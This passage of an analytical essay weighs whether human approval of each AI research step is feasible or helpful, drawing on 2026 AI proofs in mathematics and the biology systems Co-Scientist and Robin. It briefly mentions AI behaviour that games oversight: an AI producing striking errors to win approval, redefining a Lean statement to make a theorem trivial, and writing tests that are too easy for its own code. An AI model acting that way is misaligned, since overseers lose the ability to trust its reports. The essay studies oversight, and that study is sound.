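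A picture also can't be false, but an interesting reading from a control dish may come from a dirty reagent. An AI that earned approval for interesting results would have a reason to produce striking errors. Interest is therefore a safer standard for choosing a question than for judging the answer. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, likewise argue that surprising AI outputs can speed up science if people filter and test them. They also mention that people dismissed some experiments proposed by algorithms as impossible and later confirmed them, so the filter can be too strict.

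Still, overseers can't avoid these difficulties by approving only steps whose benefit they can predict. Even an AI that reasons very well can't work out how an unstudied material will behave without testing it or having an accurate simulation, which usually depends on earlier tests. Better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, but some are still necessary. Somebody has to choose which ones to run, and what scientists call taste is largely the skill, learned in a particular field, of guessing which will be informative. Like the intuition Yudkowsky described, taste comes mostly from past successes and failures, which an AI trained only on approval would learn about second-hand.

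Approving research steps because they are interesting does not screen out harmful ones. A new poison may be far more interesting than another harmless compound. Overseers who use this criterion would need a separate check for danger, like the one animal research committees provide.

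## The Navier–Stokes proof of 2026: discovery with few human decisions and a checkable result

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had produced it in under four days. OpenAI's researchers made only a few broad decisions, and nobody approved the agents' steps one by one, whereas visitors to Picbreeder had chosen every step that led to the skull image.

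### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid that can't be compressed and has a density of 1, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=-\nabla p+\nu\Delta u+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure, $\nu$ is its viscosity (high for honey and low for water), and $f$ is any external force acting on it.

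Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, but the equations might allow it because they treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. A mathematician could settle it by proving any one of four statements: that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth (statements A and B), or that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force (statements C and D).

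OpenAI's agents proved C and D. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) restates their theorem: whatever the viscosity, some smooth force can set a still fluid moving so that

$$\sup_t\|u\|_{L^2}<\infty,\qquad \limsup_{t\uparrow 1}\|u\|_{L^\infty}=\infty.$$

The first condition means that the fluid's energy stays finite, and the second means that its top speed grows without bound as time $t$ approaches 1. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and becomes long and thin.

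An outside force may sound like cheating, because anyone can write down a flow that breaks down and then calculate the force it would need:

$$f=\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u+\nabla p-\nu\Delta u.$$

But that force will normally become infinite too. The difficulty is finding a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth.

The theorem left open whether a fluid can break down with no outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a proof that it can. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Terence Tao called their proof readable but incomplete.

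### What people decided

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives enough detail to list the main points at which people chose something.

| What people decided | What they had to judge |
|---|---|
| To try a new internal model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others | Whether the model had improved enough to justify the expense |
| To give different variants of each problem to different groups of agents | Very little, because they covered every variant |
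| To add some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity | Which related problems might be within reach |
| To move agents to Navier–Stokes after others solved the Euler problem, and to show them the solution | Which problem now looked most promising |
| To switch the agents to a further-trained version of the model | Whether the new version was better |
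| To encourage groups to try different approaches | Very little |
| To pool the groups' most useful insights and prompt agents with them | When to pool, and perhaps which insights were useful |

People also gave the agents a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code, and kept them monitored and isolated. After the agents finished, another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

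The researchers' most important decision was probably to move agents after the Euler result. Nearly 100 agents had worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours, and their success surprised the researchers. The researchers then put more effort into the most promising follow-up, as the head of a laboratory would after an unexpected result. They needed to know that the Euler and Navier–Stokes problems were closely related, but they didn't have to check whether each step toward the Euler result had been sensible.

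The researchers came closest to giving mathematical guidance when they pooled insights. They used Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, to consolidate what each group had found, and the group that solved the problem received prompts based on this material. OpenAI does not say how many of these prompts there were, so people may have intervened dozens of times. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) points out that OpenAI's mathematical papers "describe no method", so it is hard to tell how much the pooling contributed. Buckmaster alleges that news of his work with Alpöge led OpenAI to concentrate on outside forces, but OpenAI says that it acted on a rumour and saw none of their work before they published it.

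All this is evidence about approval at the time of action. OpenAI's account doesn't explain how the model learned mathematics, so it doesn't help predict what a model trained only on approval could have done.

### The cost of approving each message

The agents finished about 88 hours after the first of them started, and sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. On average, that is

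$$\frac{2{,}700{,}000}{88\times3{,}600}\approx 8.5\ \text{messages a second}.$$

An overseer would need 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work, to read the messages at one minute each. To keep up with the agents, about 510 people would have had to be reading at all times.

One minute would rarely be enough to judge a message, either. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output on the problem. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, so they produced about 36,000 words of output for each message. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take about 6.5 million hours.

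Approving the research becomes manageable if each approval covers more of it. The table assumes teams of 100 agents, about the number that solved the Euler problem. Both the team size and the review times are illustrative.

| What one approval covers | Approvals needed | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 2,700,000 | 1 minute | 45,000 hours |
| One agent's work for a day | About 37,000 | 10 minutes | About 6,100 hours |
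| A team's work for eight hours | 1,100 | 30 minutes | 550 hours |
| A day's work on one of the four statements | About 15 | 2 hours | About 30 hours |

Nineteen mathematicians working in shifts could have reviewed every team every eight hours. If each team stopped for half an hour per review, the project would have taken only five or six hours longer. The reviews would also have cost little compared with solving the problem, which OpenAI executives said cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

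We could also count the whole project as one step. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked in isolation, as an AI in Byrnes's training scheme does between proposals. If we treat them as a single AI that spent all 88 hours thinking, an overseer would have had only one proposal to judge, the finished proof. Stepwise approval would then have been almost no burden. But we can count this way only because the agents could do all their research without experiments in the outside world.

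### Whether experts would have approved the route

Nineteen mathematicians could have had time to review the agents' plans, but they might have rejected the one that worked. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, said that ten years earlier "nobody believed there was a singularity for Navier-Stokes".

Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo presented evidence that the Euler equations break down in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions. They found the flow with computer simulations, and similar methods came to dominate the field. Córdoba and his doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa used a different approach that needed no computer. They combined an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, into a flow with a singularity. By 2023 they had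 done this for a version of the Euler equations, but the outside force in their solution was not smooth. Quanta credits both OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge with overcoming a similar obstacle, and reports that both relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

A panel ranking the possible routes might have put this one low. It went against the usual methods, and Scientific American describes outside forcing as the "often-ignored piece" of the prize problem. Córdoba would presumably have approved it, though, because he had spent years on it himself. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he was "a little bit in shock" at the announcement, but he was surprised that somebody had finished the work and had never thought the route unreasonable. As with Karikó's RNA research, the idea needed one well-placed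 supporter more than a consensus. OpenAI didn't need even a supporter, because it had the resources to try all four statements at once.

It is harder to know whether experts would have approved the smaller steps. In *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, Lei and Ren (2026) reworked the proof in less than three months. They replaced an infinite series of corrections with a finite construction and removed three stages. So once experts had the proof, they could follow it well enough to improve it. But an overseer who demanded a good reason for every stage might have objected to the three unnecessary ones, and the agents could have missed a valid proof while looking for a simpler one.

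### A route that experts had reason to reject

Another result from 2026 shows much more clearly what experts would have refused. In May an internal OpenAI model settled a question the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points are placed on a plane. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better, so the exponent would always approach 1 as $n$ grew. The model found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. In a simplified version of the proof, $\varepsilon$ is only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but any fixed value above zero contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

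Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof and discussed why people had missed it. After OpenAI gave the model the problem, nobody intervened until it had an answer. Thomas Bloom writes that, to do the same, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the question, try to prove Erdős wrong, think it worthwhile to extend Erdős's grid to other number systems, and know some quite specialised theory about those systems. Timothy Gowers, who had thought about the problem a little, says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

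Will Sawin explains why even an expert who tried might have given up. The obvious extension is to pick one of these other number systems and let the grid grow. A correct calculation then gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever system you pick, so there seems to be no reason to try a whole sequence of them. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and used number systems of higher and higher degree, which amounts to building grids in more and more dimensions and projecting them onto the plane. An overseer who had done Sawin's calculation would have had a good mathematical reason to refuse the step that worked, whereas the commentators on move 37 had only a first impression to go on.

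But refusing the step would have been sensible mainly because of how long it would take a human. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He thought of increasing the degree but found the idea "very scary", partly because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Suppose the idea had a 1% chance of success, and success was worth 40 weeks of ordinary progress. The attempt would then be worth 0.4 of a week, or two working days. A mathematician who expected it to take three months should refuse, while an AI that could try it in an hour should go ahead. An overseer with years of experience of human research could easily forget to adjust for the AI's speed.

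Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who wrote about the proof could have found it themselves if they had worked together for as long as they spent studying the AI's version. Nobody would have had a reason to bring them together to try before the AI succeeded. Wood also warns that we can't infer from one success how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong.

The route to this result needs few approvals if the steps are large. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. The first hint here would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to use number systems of increasing degree. Gowers thinks the complete list would be fairly short. In September, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described a multi-agent system that independently reached the construction's main idea after 15 rounds of exploration, using a publicly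 available model without internet access. Approving each round would have taken 15 approvals. However, these counts include only the steps on a path now known to succeed, and an overseer would also have had to approve many other explorations before anyone knew which would work.

Gowers also points out that someone who lacks a hint can try all the possibilities. If a hint contains $k$ bits of information, there are $2^k$ possibilities, and he gives a rough measure of difficulty as

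$$2^k+t,$$

where $t$ is the time needed to reconstruct the proof with the right hint. This helps explain how OpenAI could manage with so little human judgement on Navier–Stokes. Choosing the right one of four statements would take two bits, and OpenAI avoided the choice by trying all four. If each of 10,000 agents tried something different, together they could replace a hint of about 13 bits ($2^{13}=8{,}192$). An overseer's advice about where to look is worth less when the AI can afford to look everywhere.

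### Guidance from nobody, a non-mathematician and an expert

In October, Anthropic involved people even less when its AI, Claude, found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The task in 3-SAT is to find values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method would need time that grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. Claude's method takes $2^{o(n)}$ time, where $o(n)$ is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with $n$ as $n$ grows.

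Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the method with "no human input", using 14 million tokens. People helped only with the presentation afterwards. The Navier–Stokes agents produced about 9,000 times as much output. One person could have read all 14 million tokens in about 700 hours. An overseer could therefore have followed the work by approving fairly small steps, but this would have turned a short search into months of reading. When Anthropic posted the paper 11 days after the discovery, it stated on the label that people understood "some parts".

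A result from August shows how little a human supervisor sometimes adds. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and Claude coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound related to the problem, though not a proof of it. Anthropic says that most of Sumner's messages were encouragement, such as "keep going". Withdrawing approval after the 650 failures would have seemed reasonable, but it would have prevented this result.

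The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, released in November, involved far more human guidance. Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student, and he worked on it with Claude for months. He knew of two ideas that worked well together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to a corresponding setting for the full problem. Claude then moved well ahead of him, proposing a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ operations called theta lifts for a calculation involving numbers up to $X$. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but once he had seen it, he couldn't think what else the number of lifts could be.

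Alpöge is the closest of these people to the overseer that defenders of stepwise approval have in mind. He chose the direction, understood the field, and could see the point of a suggestion he hadn't thought of. But he could let Claude continue without understanding every step himself. It is also unclear how much his guidance mattered. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) says that Alpöge's successes with AI must reflect some mixture of skill and access to better models and more computing power. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model attempting the same problem with and without an expert.

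### Whether mathematics is shallow

Richard Ngo's prediction that AI could do mathematics "shallowly" remains unsettled, although mathematicians have read some of the reasoning behind these results. The best evidence for the prediction comes from Erdős's problem. Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and eventually getting lucky. Arul Shankar read the record of the model's reasoning and saw that the model ran quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. But Shankar also thought the model had shown original and ingenious ideas, and Gowers noted that each recorded step might have had a lot more thought behind it.

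The Navier–Stokes messages are also hard to classify as shallow or deep. The agents sent about 500 a minute, which suggests many shallow thoughts, but the average message had 36,000 words of work behind it, which could include deep ones. No one can yet say how deep the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is either, because no human has read its 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

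Mathematics, like Go, has an exact test of success, and that may explain AI's progress better than the shallowness of mathematical reasoning does. If so, we shouldn't expect the same progress in a science that lacks such a test, even if its reasoning is shallow.

### Approving the statement instead of the steps

Nobody had to approve the steps in these proofs because a bad step could do little damage. An agent that follows a bad idea in mathematics wastes some computing time. If it then presents a false proof in Lean, a program called the kernel rejects it. The kernel checks that each line follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, regardless of how the author thought of them.

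People still have to check a few things. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any AI-written Lean proof:

- whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means
- whether the code compiles
- whether it proves that statement
- whether it relies on a bug in the kernel

Computers can answer nearly all of this, but people must judge what the statement means. A longer proof doesn't make that judgement harder. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fills 175,187 files, and reading it at ten seconds a line would take about 47,000 hours. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, instead explained why the proof's five main theorems state what they should, and ran four machine checks on the rest. All four checks passed the day after the announcement.

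A checkable result protects against errors much better than a respected expert who reads every page. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI or Lean. An expert had already spent months reading it, but within about eight hours other readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

A reliable check also allows an AI to try any number of ideas. If a test wrongly passes a worthless idea with probability $\alpha$, then $N$ worthless ideas will produce an average of $N\alpha$ false successes. Claude's 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis produced no false theorem. If 650 useless drugs were each tested once at the usual 5% significance threshold, about 32 would appear to work (650 × 0.05). An overseer in medicine therefore has to consider which ideas the AI tests and how many it has already tried,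 but an overseer in mathematics can ignore both.

Lean has limits even in mathematics. An AI could cheat by changing a definition so that a hard theorem became trivial, so the checkers compared the Riemann proof's statement with one that people had written earlier. The check also covers only the Lean code. Torres describes an October paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written proof. The theorem is still true, but the Lean check doesn't establish that the explanation people would read to understand it is correct. A correct proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved well while they looked for it. OpenAI relied on monitoring and isolation for that.

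Few other sciences can check a result as well as mathematics can check a proof. Some parts of computing come close, since anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Tests of ordinary software are weaker because they can be too easy, like the ones the model wrote for its own programs. An aircraft wing design can pass wind tunnel tests but may still fail after 20 years of use. History and philosophy may have no decisive test.

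On 25 November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of work with GPT-6 Astra. A computer could in principle confirm that the theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but it would take measurements to confirm that the assumptions hold in nature. Biologists face the same problem much earlier in their work, because even a modest claim about a cell has to be tested on cells. Someone then has to decide which experiments are safe and worth the time, and no program can check the answer afterwards.

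## AI proposes, scientists choose: drug and biology findings with a human at each experiment

Two AI systems for biology already work under something close to stepwise approval. Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, propose hypotheses and experiments, and scientists choose which experiments to run and then run them. Nature published results from both in May 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), both teams insist that a scientist would always be in the loop.

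In both systems, scientists give approval only at the time of action. The underlying general-purpose language models were not trained on these scientists' choices, so the systems provide no evidence of how training on approval would affect an AI's ideas.

### A tournament of hypotheses

A scientist starts Co-Scientist by describing a research goal in ordinary language (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2025). Several copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 model, each with different instructions, then divide up the work. One searches the literature and writes hypotheses. Another reviews each hypothesis by breaking it into assumptions and looking for earlier work. The reviewer needs web search to recognize earlier work. In a test, it scored already published ideas 6.14 out of 10 for novelty without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

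A third copy runs a tournament. Every hypothesis starts with 1,200 points, and pairs of hypotheses meet in simulated debates. The winner gains points under the Elo system, which chess players use. In its standard form, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends on their ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning. Another copy combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The revised hypotheses enter the tournament as new competitors, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. A further copy summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other copies' instructions, so the system can improve during a run without retraining.

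A high rating means that a language model picked the idea over others, which doesn't establish that the idea is true. On hard science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often right. Experts also ranked proposals from four systems for 11 open problems, without knowing which system had written each one. Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36 (1 is best), only slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give.

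### Drugs for leukaemia and liver disease

In the first laboratory test, the team looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates and picked five, which the team tested on cancer cells in dishes. In a second round, the team asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer, and experts picked three. The team also tested drug combinations. A group at Stanford University tested Co-Scientist's ideas for liver fibrosis (scarring).

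| Search | What people tested | What worked in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Single drugs for leukaemia | 5 of 30 candidates | 3 |
| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | 7 | 5 in one type of cell, 3 in another, 2 in both |
| Targets for liver fibrosis drugs | 3 | 2 |

These are good success rates, but it is hard to know how good, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish and the team didn't test randomly chosen drugs for comparison.

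KIRA6, the most promising drug from the second round, halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while halving the growth of cells without leukaemia took 180. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell required 870 and 1,750, so a dose that slowed those cancers would harm the healthy comparison cells more than the cancer cells.

The strongest drug from the first round, binimetinib, had already shown little benefit in a trial with heavily pretreated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in treatment. But when the team later asked which patients the drug might suit, the system chose frail, heavily pretreated ones. An expert would want to question that choice before approving a trial.

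*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that the evidence justifies concluding only that the system generated candidates with some support from tests on cells, in projects guided by experts. None of the drugs has yet helped a patient with the target disease.

The liver project is a rare case in which an overseer's own choices can be compared with the AI's. Gary Peltz, who led the project, had chosen two drugs himself after decades in the field. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), both failed, while two of the three that Co-Scientist suggested blocked the scarring. With so few drugs, this could easily be luck. If two of the five were going to work whoever chose them, both would be among the AI's three 30% of the time. But Peltz did approve tests of drugs he hadn't picked, which defenders of stepwise approval say a good overseer can do.

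PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that his team also told the system to look at epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that affect how genes behave without altering the DNA sequence. This narrowed the search before the AI had proposed anything, and it may have been the most valuable human contribution.

### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

The AI system Robin needs only the name of a disease to start. FutureHouse gave it dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system reviewed 151 papers and suggested ten mechanisms that might be worth targeting, with a laboratory test for each. Its first choice was to help a layer of support cells behind the retina swallow debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 drugs that might do this.

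A language model then ranked the drugs by comparing them in pairs. FutureHouse had based the model's instructions on experts' comparisons of Robin's proposals, so the ranking already roughly reflected the experts' preferences before anyone chose from it. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten ideas were also in the experts' top ten.

The judge was also more consistent than the experts. Shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, and the experts did so only 61% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. If an expert leans toward one drug and picks it with probability $p$ each time, then

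$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.61,\qquad p\approx0.73.$$

An expert would therefore go against her own usual preference about a quarter of the time. These mistakes are random, so a second look before approval would correct many of them.

People tested the top five drugs. One of them, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more. Robin suggested measuring how the drug changed the activity of the cells' genes, and people ran that experiment. Robin analyzed the data and found that a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells had become three times as active. Robin then used the first results to propose more drugs, and people tested ten of them. Ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, did best. Doctors in Japan already use it to treat glaucoma, so its safety in the eye is fairly well understood.

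Robin calculated that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold, but a human who analysed the same data found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the main difference in method as a correction for background light, which they say was minimal, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Both analyses support the drug, but an overseer who saw only Robin's would have planned the next experiment around an effect more than four times as large as the human analysis showed. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, and they accept that a fair comparison of the two drugs would need more doses.

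### Where people decided

People made several choices that affected the results of the Robin project. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless calls the project's intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", and *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places Robin and Co-Scientist at the highest level of autonomy that AI scientists have reached so far.

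| Stage | Co-Scientist, first leukaemia test | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Experts chose the disease and limited the search to a list of 2,300 approved drugs | People named the disease |
| What people saw | 30 ranked candidates, with reasons | 30 ranked drugs, with a report on the case for and against each |
| Choosing drugs | Oncologists picked five for their known effects on the disease | People took the top five, and later tested ten more |
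| Designing the test | People followed standard methods and chose cell types with the system's advice | Robin proposed the test and people changed the material |
| Running the test | People | People |
| Analysing the data | People | Robin, with a human check |

For the test, Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of the retina's light-sensing cells, the debris they have to clear in the eye. The team used fluorescent beads instead because they were available. That probably saved time, but it made the result less relevant to the disease. FutureHouse later repeated the work in human retinal cells.

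Neither team reports a rejected proposal that later proved right, but finding one would have required testing the rejects. The oncologists left 25 of their 30 candidates untested, and Ghareeb and colleagues report no results for 25 of Robin's first 30. (FutureHouse's announcement puts the first batch at ten drugs instead of five, which would leave 20.) Testing a random sample of the rejects alongside the chosen drugs would give a direct estimate of how many good ideas scientists reject. It would add little work, since one plate of cells has room for dozens of small tests.

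The oncologists' criteria favoured drugs that act on several processes already linked to relapse and treatment resistance. A drug that worked for a reason nobody had thought of would have had little chance, and another panel of oncologists would probably have rejected it too.

### How new the findings were

The Robin team says that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, but the idea behind it was less new. Researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease. Robin's search had found a paper in which the ROCK inhibitor Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors swallow more. In 2021, Yingyu Mao and Silvia Finnemann had reported that blocking ROCK restored swallowing in retinal cells that lacked an important receptor. Finnemann later became an author of the Nature version of the Robin paper, *A Multi-agent System for Automating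 Scientific Discovery* (2026).

The team conceded that the finding was not yet a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. When critics online called the finding obvious in retrospect, FutureHouse's Andrew White took this as a sign that they believed it, and said it would eventually help patients. A better reply is that connections that seem obvious in retrospect can go unnoticed for years. By 2010, scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on its target. That same action protects hearing, but nobody noticed until researchers tested large numbers of drugs ten years later. An AI that makes such connections sooner is useful even if any specialist could have made them.

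Still, ripasudil is hardly a novel discovery in the strict sense, because an expert on ROCK could have proposed it in advance. Robin's other candidate, KL001, has a stronger claim to novelty. It is an experimental drug that affects cells' daily rhythm, and FutureHouse knows of no earlier suggestion that this could help retinal cells clear debris.

Co-Scientist's best-known result raises the same doubts. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade studying pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria, sometimes carrying resistance to antibiotics. These pieces build their own protein shells but need tails to get into new cells. The team had found, but not yet published, that the pieces take tails from many viruses, which lets them enter many species. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received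 only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. Two days later, it returned five hypotheses, with the right one at the top.

New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* points out that the system had a 2023 paper by the same team that contained much of the answer. Penadés agreed that "everything was already published, but in different bits", but said other AI systems had failed the same test, some even when they had the paper with the answer in it. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher at Queen Mary University of London, was unsurprised that an AI could combine existing information in a new way, and called Google's study "more of a showcase paper".

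In 2023 the team thought the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. New Scientist suggests that Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limit. If so, an overseer who knew the field well would have had a good reason to reject the hypothesis. Penadés recognised it at once in 2024, but he already knew it was true. Google DeepMind says the insight would have saved his team years, but this assumes the team would have chosen to test it.

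His reaction to the other four hypotheses is better evidence, because he didn't know whether they were right. *Sparks of original thought*, an online forum discussion, quotes him as saying that all of them made sense, and that one was an idea his team had never considered and was now working on. Evidently an expert can approve an AI's idea that he would not have had himself, at least when he can see why it might be true.

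### The same system with and without checkpoints

None of this shows what the systems would have found without a person choosing. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents working with and without human review in machine-learning research, where experiments run on a computer. People supplied a research question, and the agents reviewed the literature, planned and ran experiments, and wrote a paper. The agents either worked alone or had a person check each stage and then let them continue or send the work back with notes. Researchers then scored the papers.

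| Score | Without checkpoints | With checkpoints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 | +0.58 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 | +0.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 | +0.48 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.63 | +0.23 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 | +0.03 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 | −0.05 |

The checkpoints made the papers more competent without making them more or less important. That importance didn't fall is mildly encouraging for defenders of approval, but these agents used models from 2024 and had little originality for an overseer to suppress. Even with human help, their papers scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at a leading conference.

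The comparison is also rough because the scores without checkpoints are averages over three AI models, while the version with checkpoints mostly used one of them. Compared with that model's scores alone, the gain in quality falls from 0.75 to 0.45, but the overall gain stays the same. The people at the checkpoints also gave advice, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from their power to say no. Some were frustrated because they found it hard to make the agents do exactly what they had in mind.

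Gottweis and colleagues report something similar for Co-Scientist. They entered experts' best guesses on 15 problems into the tournament and let the system refine them. The refined guesses eventually scored higher than the hypotheses the system had come up with alone, but the scores were the system's own, and nobody tested the refined guesses in a laboratory.

In the second leukaemia round, the system generated ideas without expert feedback, but experts still chose what to test, so it was not a full test of working without people. One drug in three worked, compared with three in five in the first round, but the second round was harder because it ruled out drugs with earlier evidence.

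### Three hours of judgement, four days of waiting

Approval is much cheaper in these projects than it would have been for the Navier–Stokes proof, whose agents sent about eight messages a second. For the leukaemia study, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours choosing what to test. The cells then spent 72 to 96 hours in contact with the drugs. If an approval takes $a$ hours and the experiment takes $w$, the share of the total time that goes on approval is

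$$\frac{a}{a+w}.$$

If approval took three hours, it made up 3–4% of the time counted, and the share would be lower if we included the time needed to grow the cells. Someone had to choose which drugs to test anyway, because the laboratory wasn't going to test all 30, so human approval added almost no extra work.

Waiting for approval can take much longer than the overseer spends reading the proposal. If the oncologists met only once a week, a proposal could wait longer for their meeting than the cells spent in the drug. A team can avoid some of this delay by reviewing the next batch while the current one is running, unless the choice of the next batch depends on the current results.

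Ada Fang, Marinka Zitnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that AI gets sparse, delayed and noisy feedback in biology because each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Checking a mathematical result, by contrast, takes almost no time or money.

This weakens the case for outcome-based training as well as the case against approval. AlphaGo had a vast number of finished games to learn from, whereas Robin's first round produced results for five drugs. An AI can't learn much scientific intuition from five noisy results, so it would lose less in biology than in Go by learning from an expert's forecasts instead. Zitnik and colleagues want AI systems to learn from experimental results over time, but expect scientists to keep choosing the experiments. The AI would keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind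 it, which would give an overseer some of the context that Byrnes's aeroplane auditor lacked.

Automated laboratories could change these ratios. Google DeepMind, which is building one, says that they are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. They also can't make cells grow faster, so for slow experiments like the leukaemia tests, they would increase the number of experiments more than the speed of each one. The delay from approval would stay small, but reviewers would have more to read. If a laboratory tested 3,000 drugs a week, reviewing them at six minutes each would take 300 hours, or more than seven people working full time. That pace assumes that all 30 leukaemia candidates could be reviewed in three hours.

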